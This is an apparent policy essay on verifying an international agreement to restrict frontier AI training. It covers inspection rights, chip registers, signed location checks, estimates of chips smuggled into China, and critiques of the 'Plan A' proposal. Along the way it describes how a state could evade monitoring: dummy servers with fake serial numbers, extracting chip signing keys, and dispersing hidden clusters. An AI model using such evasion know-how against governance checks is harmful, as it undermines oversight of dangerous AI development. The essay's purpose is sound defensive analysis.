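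Governments may not use a legal right to fast inspections. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 visits a year to nuclear facilities that the other had declared, until the two governments suspended the inspections in 2020. Rahman offers these visits as a more encouraging precedent, but describes them as challenge inspections carried out 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. They show that rivals can accept regular visits to sites they have declared, which is much easier than opening a building whose purpose they deny.

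MIRI's version would let the United States and China order inspections of sites they suspected or sites chosen at random. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes international search warrants covering files and computers as well as buildings. One possible safeguard is approval by an international judge, whom the parties would appoint with the host country's consent. Such a warrant would give inspectors access to the evidence that the chemical weapons rules let a state hide. A judge could stop a rival from demanding searches just to collect secrets, but would need time to decide.

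### Military bases and trade secrets

Governments have a legitimate reason to limit what inspectors see, because the weights of a leading model are valuable to competitors and easy to copy. An inspector who could read everything in a data center could therefore do more harm than one who walked through an enrichment hall.

Most proposals try to solve this by having a machine do the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a data center that both sides would build and verify together. It could run tests on secret information without revealing it to either side. Each country would also install verification hardware in its own data centers. According to the report, this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a great deal of information could enter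 a jointly secured cluster but only a short answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", could leave. Some AI chips already have security features for this kind of confidential test, and the British government's AI Security Institute has tried them with the AI company Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack the current versions.

These arrangements work at sites where the owner cooperates, but they would be much less useful if inspectors suspected a secret data center on a military base and the government said the building held something else. The Oxford report is pessimistic about the military side of AI more generally and expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

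Counting chips might be an acceptable compromise. Baker and colleagues argue that which chips a country owns is less sensitive information than what it does with them, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspectors on a military base could determine whether the base had an unregistered cluster without reading any files. If the government then registered the cluster, it would still need a way to show that the chips were not training a forbidden model.

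### Who has to prove what?

A state's accusers will rarely have complete evidence, so an agreement has to settle what happens when inspectors are refused entry or find something ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as both a sign of an underlying violation and a violation in itself. Such a rule would have simplified the 2020 dispute over Varamin and "Marivan". Teague and colleagues similarly note that a state would attract suspicion if it rejected underwater sensors or surveys that the other parties had accepted.

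Such a presumption would let governments respond sooner, but it would not get inspectors into the building. It could also lead governments to punish an innocent state that refused inspection because it feared espionage or an attack. That risk would be smaller if inspectors could offer a limited visit first, such as one to count the chips, because an innocent state would have less reason to refuse.

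Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks there, or require the owner to switch off a cluster temporarily. After that, governments could impose partial penalties. These steps would partly address Gambill's complaint about the Iran deal's penalties. A temporary shutdown is especially useful because it stops a suspected training run while the dispute continues, but it requires the state to admit that the cluster exists and then comply.

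If inspectors find a hidden cluster in a company's warehouse, they may not know whom to blame, because the government may say that it knew nothing. Baker and colleagues would expect a government to discover violations on its own territory before foreigners do, and to report them, so they would treat its silence as evidence of complicity. That gives an honest government a good reason to search its own companies. The inference is fair for a site that uses 150 MW, which a government could hardly overlook, but much weaker for a room with 20 chips, which the government might have as much trouble finding as anyone else.

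## Can tracking chips do for AI what tracking supplies did for Iran?

A hidden data center is useless without chips, and very few companies can make advanced ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart therefore suggest tracking chips from the factory onward. They would still look for secret data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

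Two of their reasons are that secret data centers may be hard to detect and that newer training methods let many separate sites act as one, so inspectors who find only the large sites could miss a large training run. A third is that chips are closer than buildings to what an agreement would limit, since a building matters only because of the chips inside it. The last is that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposal discussed below, names Nvidia and Huawei among the few designers of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few manufacturers.

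All this assumes that advanced AI will keep needing a lot of compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) predicts that AI developers will rely on compute even more as their systems gain wider abilities. That may be true of the most advanced systems, but the compute needed for any given level of ability keeps falling, so inspectors would have to worry about ever smaller numbers of missing chips.

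### Keeping count

Scher and Thiergart's method is to locate the chips at one point in time and then keep them under watch. The first count would rely on each country's declarations, which inspectors would check in person, or on monitoring at the factories. After that, the basic check is a subtraction:

missing chips = first count + chips made since − chips scrapped − chips found at declared sites

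Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first count finds a million chips, factories make 200,000 more over the next year, and owners scrap 50,000 in front of inspectors. The declared sites should then hold 1,150,000. If inspectors find 1,140,000, somebody has to explain what happened to the other 10,000.

Tracking chips should be easier than accounting for uranium. Chips can be counted individually and don't collect in pipes, so an owner could not blame a shortage on an inefficient process, as Gambill expected Iran to do. Chips do fail, but inspectors could insist on seeing the broken ones before removing them from the register.

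The register would also need a record of each transfer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that the US government require notice whenever an export-controlled chip leaves the US, moves between foreign countries or changes owners. If the chip later disappeared, investigators would know who had it last.

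Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how such a check might work. According to reporting collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but the count does not show where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

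Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, without any new technology. Reading the labels would not be enough, though. American prosecutors have accused three people of diverting servers to China, and FDD (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly placed "dummy" servers with false serial numbers in American warehouses before customs inspections. The charges are unproven, but this is an obvious trick for a cheating state to copy. Inspectors could guard against it by choosing machines at random and having them run a calculation that a dummy could not do.

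### Asking a chip where it is

Chips could also help prove their location. Servers in known places would send a chip messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from the server. A chip could delay its reply to seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

Each chip would sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could load it into another device, leave that device at the registered site and move the chip anywhere. They think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on these checks. Older chips could be fitted with a second, secure processor, which they estimate researchers could design and test in under two years.

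CNAS proposed a software version for export controls, in which foreign owners would periodically prove that their chips were not in China. Under an agreement with China, chips could lawfully be in the country, so the check would have to be precise enough to distinguish a registered data center from a tunnel 50 kilometers away. Light travels that distance and back in a third of a millisecond. Ordinary network delays can easily be longer, so the timing server would probably have to be inside the registered site.

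A chip moved to a secret data center would not respond to checks. That could alert inspectors soon after the move, but they would still need satellites, informers or luck to find the chip. They would at least know how many chips were missing. Heinonen had no such figure for centrifuges that Iran might have been hiding.

### What corresponds to ore, rotors and imports?

Some of the controls on Iran's supplies have close counterparts for AI, but one of the most important does not:

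| Supply control in Iran | Counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Counting centrifuges | Counting finished AI chips | Chips can do other work until the day of the violation |
| Counting rotor tubes and bellows | Counting chip dies and memory chips | Foreign companies make many of the parts |
| Monitoring the machines that make rotors | Inspecting chip factories | A factory is much harder to hide or copy |
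| Monitoring yellowcake | None | Data and electricity are available almost everywhere |
| Procurement channel | Registering every transfer | A register can cover domestic sales too |

A finished AI chip combines memory chips with dies, the pieces of silicon that carry its circuits. A state could stockpile both and assemble them later, as Iran could have done with rotor tubes.

AI training has no counterpart to yellowcake, which is a serious weakness for chip tracking. Hidden centrifuges would still have needed tons of uranium, but a state that secretly kept enough AI chips would need only a building, power and staff.

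Making new chips in secret would be much harder than making new centrifuges. Iran could move centrifuge production from Karaj to Isfahan within months, but nobody could move an advanced chip factory that quickly. Inspectors monitoring AI would therefore have fewer steps to watch than nuclear inspectors, but stronger control over the most important one, chip production.

A chip register could also avoid a weakness in the JCPOA, which did not require Iran to declare machines it used for non-nuclear purposes, such as making missiles. The register could cover every advanced chip, whatever its owner says it is for. If governments exempted military chips, they would recreate the weakness.

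The register could still leave out ordinary electronics. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defense of such rules, points out that an H100 costs $40,000, so a phone or laptop that costs less does not contain one.

### How many chips have already leaked?

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The smuggling since then is the best available evidence of how people get chips past such controls.

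CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers started with reports of large-scale smuggling from six news outlets. One broker reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Some smugglers labeled their shipments as tea or toys.

The researchers then modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they buy, so the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly draws plausible values for each unknown and calculates the result, to get a range of possible totals instead of a single answer.

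The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. That is close to the model's median, but CNAS calls the listings data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI later estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. It reached this figure by examining both the selling and the buying side of the trade.

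On the export side, Epoch AI added up public allegations of chip diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It estimated that a quarter of the diverted chips had probably come to light, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. Its median estimate of the total was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

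For the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, a wider range for 2025, and sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per dealer. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypassed the dealers, and arrived at a median of 700,000.

The two medians confirm each other less strongly than their closeness suggests. Two cases, Megaspeed and the accusations against employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly nine tenths of the listed allegations. The Supermicro indictment describes $2.5 billion in sales to a front company but explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The US attorney accused the defendants of diverting "massive quantities" of servers, according to the Justice Department. Epoch AI also averaged its two estimates, which narrowed the final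 range by an amount that depends partly on how it combined them.

Documented cases add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that searched trade and procurement records, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in total that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $40,000 per chip, that is a few hundred chips. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These cases are good evidence of how chips reach China, but they don't help much in estimating the total number.

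Newer chips also make smuggling easier. Epoch AI's medians imply that the average smuggled chip in 2024 had slightly less computing capacity than an H100, while the average in 2025 had about 1.7 times as much. A smuggler could move the same capacity in fewer boxes. Similarly, better centrifuges would have allowed a secret plant in Iran to be smaller.

### Smuggling is different from cheating on a shared register

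American export controls rely on one government to stop sales to buyers in a country that does not support the rules. Selling a controlled chip is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so dealers could advertise openly. The American agency in charge was also short of money. CNAS estimated that smugglers' likely profits from three cases were more than double the agency's annual enforcement budget.

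Under a shared register, both governments would have agreed to the rules. Chinese police could seize unregistered clusters, and a company that bought smuggled chips would have to hide them from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors. Private smuggling would be much riskier, so the estimates for 2024 and 2025 probably overstate how fast companies would smuggle chips under such an agreement.

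The smuggling cases may understate what a government could do. A state that meant to cheat could falsify its factories' output figures, tell its police not to look, and have its intelligence service run the front companies. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent of this kind. Smugglers' success against an underfunded agency is weak evidence of how well such a state would do against inspectors at factories and data centers, because both sides would be much stronger.

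Epoch AI's total also excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, which American rules generally permit. A register could not be used to detect a customer in another country using such chips for forbidden training, because the chips would be where their owner said they were. Inspectors would have to monitor how the chips were used in the declared data center.

### Chips made before the count

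The evidence on smuggling helps most in judging the first count, because the smuggled chips are already in China. Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. On that basis, Epoch's full range is about 1 to 7% of the world's AI compute.

Inspectors in Iran could count only the centrifuges they were shown, but records from Nvidia and TSMC would give chip inspectors an independent list of chips. But the records for a smuggled chip may end at a front company in another country. Even an honest Chinese government might have trouble finding all the smuggled chips, since dozens of dealers sold them, sometimes in small lots.

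An agreement could give owners a limited time to register smuggled chips without punishment. American officials might object to legalizing what their export rules had banned. I think the amnesty would be worth accepting, because owners who won't be punished have less reason to hide their chips, and inspectors can watch a registered cluster.

Export controls therefore have mixed effects on a future register. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also push some sales into a market with poor records. Legal sales would leave better records but also give China more computing power. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in December 2025 that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would give the country's AI ambitions "a real boost".

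Inspectors would have no foreign sales records for chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China, so the first count would depend on China's declarations, just as the count of Iranian centrifuges depended on Iran's. Inspectors could compare factory logs with purchases of materials and equipment, but China would have written many of those records.

For now, China makes relatively few AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment cited estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many as Chinese producers in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026, adjusted for performance. At the second ratio, China would make about 2% of the combined output. To hide 1.5% of that combined output using only chips from its own factories, it would have to conceal about three quarters of what they made. That would be hard once inspectors were in the factories, but China's share could grow before any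 agreement took effect.

Stockpiled parts could make the first count too low. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies and also stockpiled a year's supply of memory chips. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss both. A buyer can also hide its identity from suppliers, as Huawei did, which casts doubt on Alexander's claim that establishing control over the chip supply would be "easy". An agreement would have to count parts as well as chips, much as the JCPOA counted rotor tubes not yet in centrifuges.

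### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal based on tracking chips is Plan A, which a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side could audit. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

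The MIRI draft would ban training above a fixed limit, while Plan A would let companies train more capable models in the monitored data centers. Both countries would raise Plan A's ceiling on capabilities at the same rate, and later pause at about the level of the best human experts. They would also try to slow the discovery of more efficient algorithms.

The plan's supporters measure the missing chips in slightly different ways. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. Alexander says inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's own analysis of secret projects, which estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation" and gives this range an 80% probability.

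That estimate assumes that the United States carries out its part competently and that China begins diverting chips one year before the agreement. It may be too low if either assumption is wrong. Negotiations could easily take longer than a year, and a government that expected its chips to be counted would have a reason to hide some during them. The team behind the estimate reports that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

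How many chips China could hide also depends on whether the percentage refers to its own chips or the world's. Alexander writes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in audited data centers, while the plan's analysis refers to a share of the world's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.5% of those would give it 30,000, while hiding chips equal to 1.5% of the world's stock would give it 330,000, about a sixth of everything it had.

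### What could the missing chips do?

The formula used earlier shows how long a hidden stock would need for a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP:

| Share of world stock missing | H100-equivalents | Time for 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 22 months |
| 1% | 220,000 | 66 days |
| 1.5% | 330,000 | 44 days |
| 3% | 660,000 | 22 days |

So inspectors could account for 98.5% of the world's chips and still miss enough to finish the run in 44 days. If efficiency tripled each year, then two years later the same chips could get an equally good result in about five days. The 3% row corresponds to Epoch AI's median for chips smuggled by the end of 2025, so failing to register those chips would alone leave a larger gap than Plan A expects.

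These times assume the chips can work together efficiently. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, 330,000 H100-equivalents would need about 330 megawatts, more than the published figure for xAI's Colossus. One site that large would be hard to conceal, so the violator would probably spread the chips over many smaller sites and accept slower training. Tracking and satellite searches therefore complement each other, because tracking limits how many chips a violator can hide and satellites make it risky to keep them together.

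The same percentage will also amount to more chips as the world's stock grows. Plan A estimates that the median secret project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the project would have less than 1% of the total. It could still finish the run in about ten days.

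### Would a hidden project still fall behind?

Plan A responds that a secret project would have far less computing power than the monitored ones. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the monitored world uses about 100 million of its 200 million for AI research and development, or 200 times as much. The secret project might break the rules within weeks, but it would take much longer to build AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate as more than a decade.

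The 44 days is the time needed to finish one forbidden training run, while the decade is the time needed to overtake everyone else. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would flagrantly violate the MIRI draft and might produce the most capable AI in the world if everyone else had obeyed the ban. Under Plan A, rivals might already have better models in monitored data centers, so a secret copy of last year's technology would be less useful.

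One of the authors argued in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, but might give it a real one in a world that had stopped AI development and dismantled its chip industry. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes safety from secret projects depend on allowing a great deal of open AI development. Someone who thinks open development is the main danger would not accept that trade.

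The estimate of a decade also depends on computing power being the main source of progress. Plan A would let the monitored data centers grow and try to restrain algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to secret projects. But it would also make AI research public, so a hidden project could use every published discovery. A commenter warned that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Then an advantage of 200 to one in chips might no longer protect anyone.

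For the same reason, secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI systems had already greatly accelerated AI research, according to *Additional research for Plan A*. A government that hid chips would then already have AI that could help it use them.

Tom Davidson, another critic, compares the large stock of monitored chips to "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Tracking cannot fix this breakout problem, since everyone would already know where the chips were. Part of the authors' answer is what one of them calls "mutually assured chip destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centers if the deal failed. That could deter a breakout, but only if both governments believed the threat.

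Another commenter proposed destroying many of the chips, the chip factories and the machines needed to equip them. The commenter estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, and argued that a government could monitor factories more easily than it could restrain ideas. The author who replied thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project could pull ahead in about a decade while nobody else was developing AI. The commenter thought there was an over 70% chance that spies would discover such a project.

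The same commenter doubted that the hidden chips would last, and thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed a decade would have to replace its chips halfway through, when inspectors would be watching the factories. Spare chips or lighter use might let the project run longer. But the longer it ran, the harder it would be to rely only on chips hidden before the first count.
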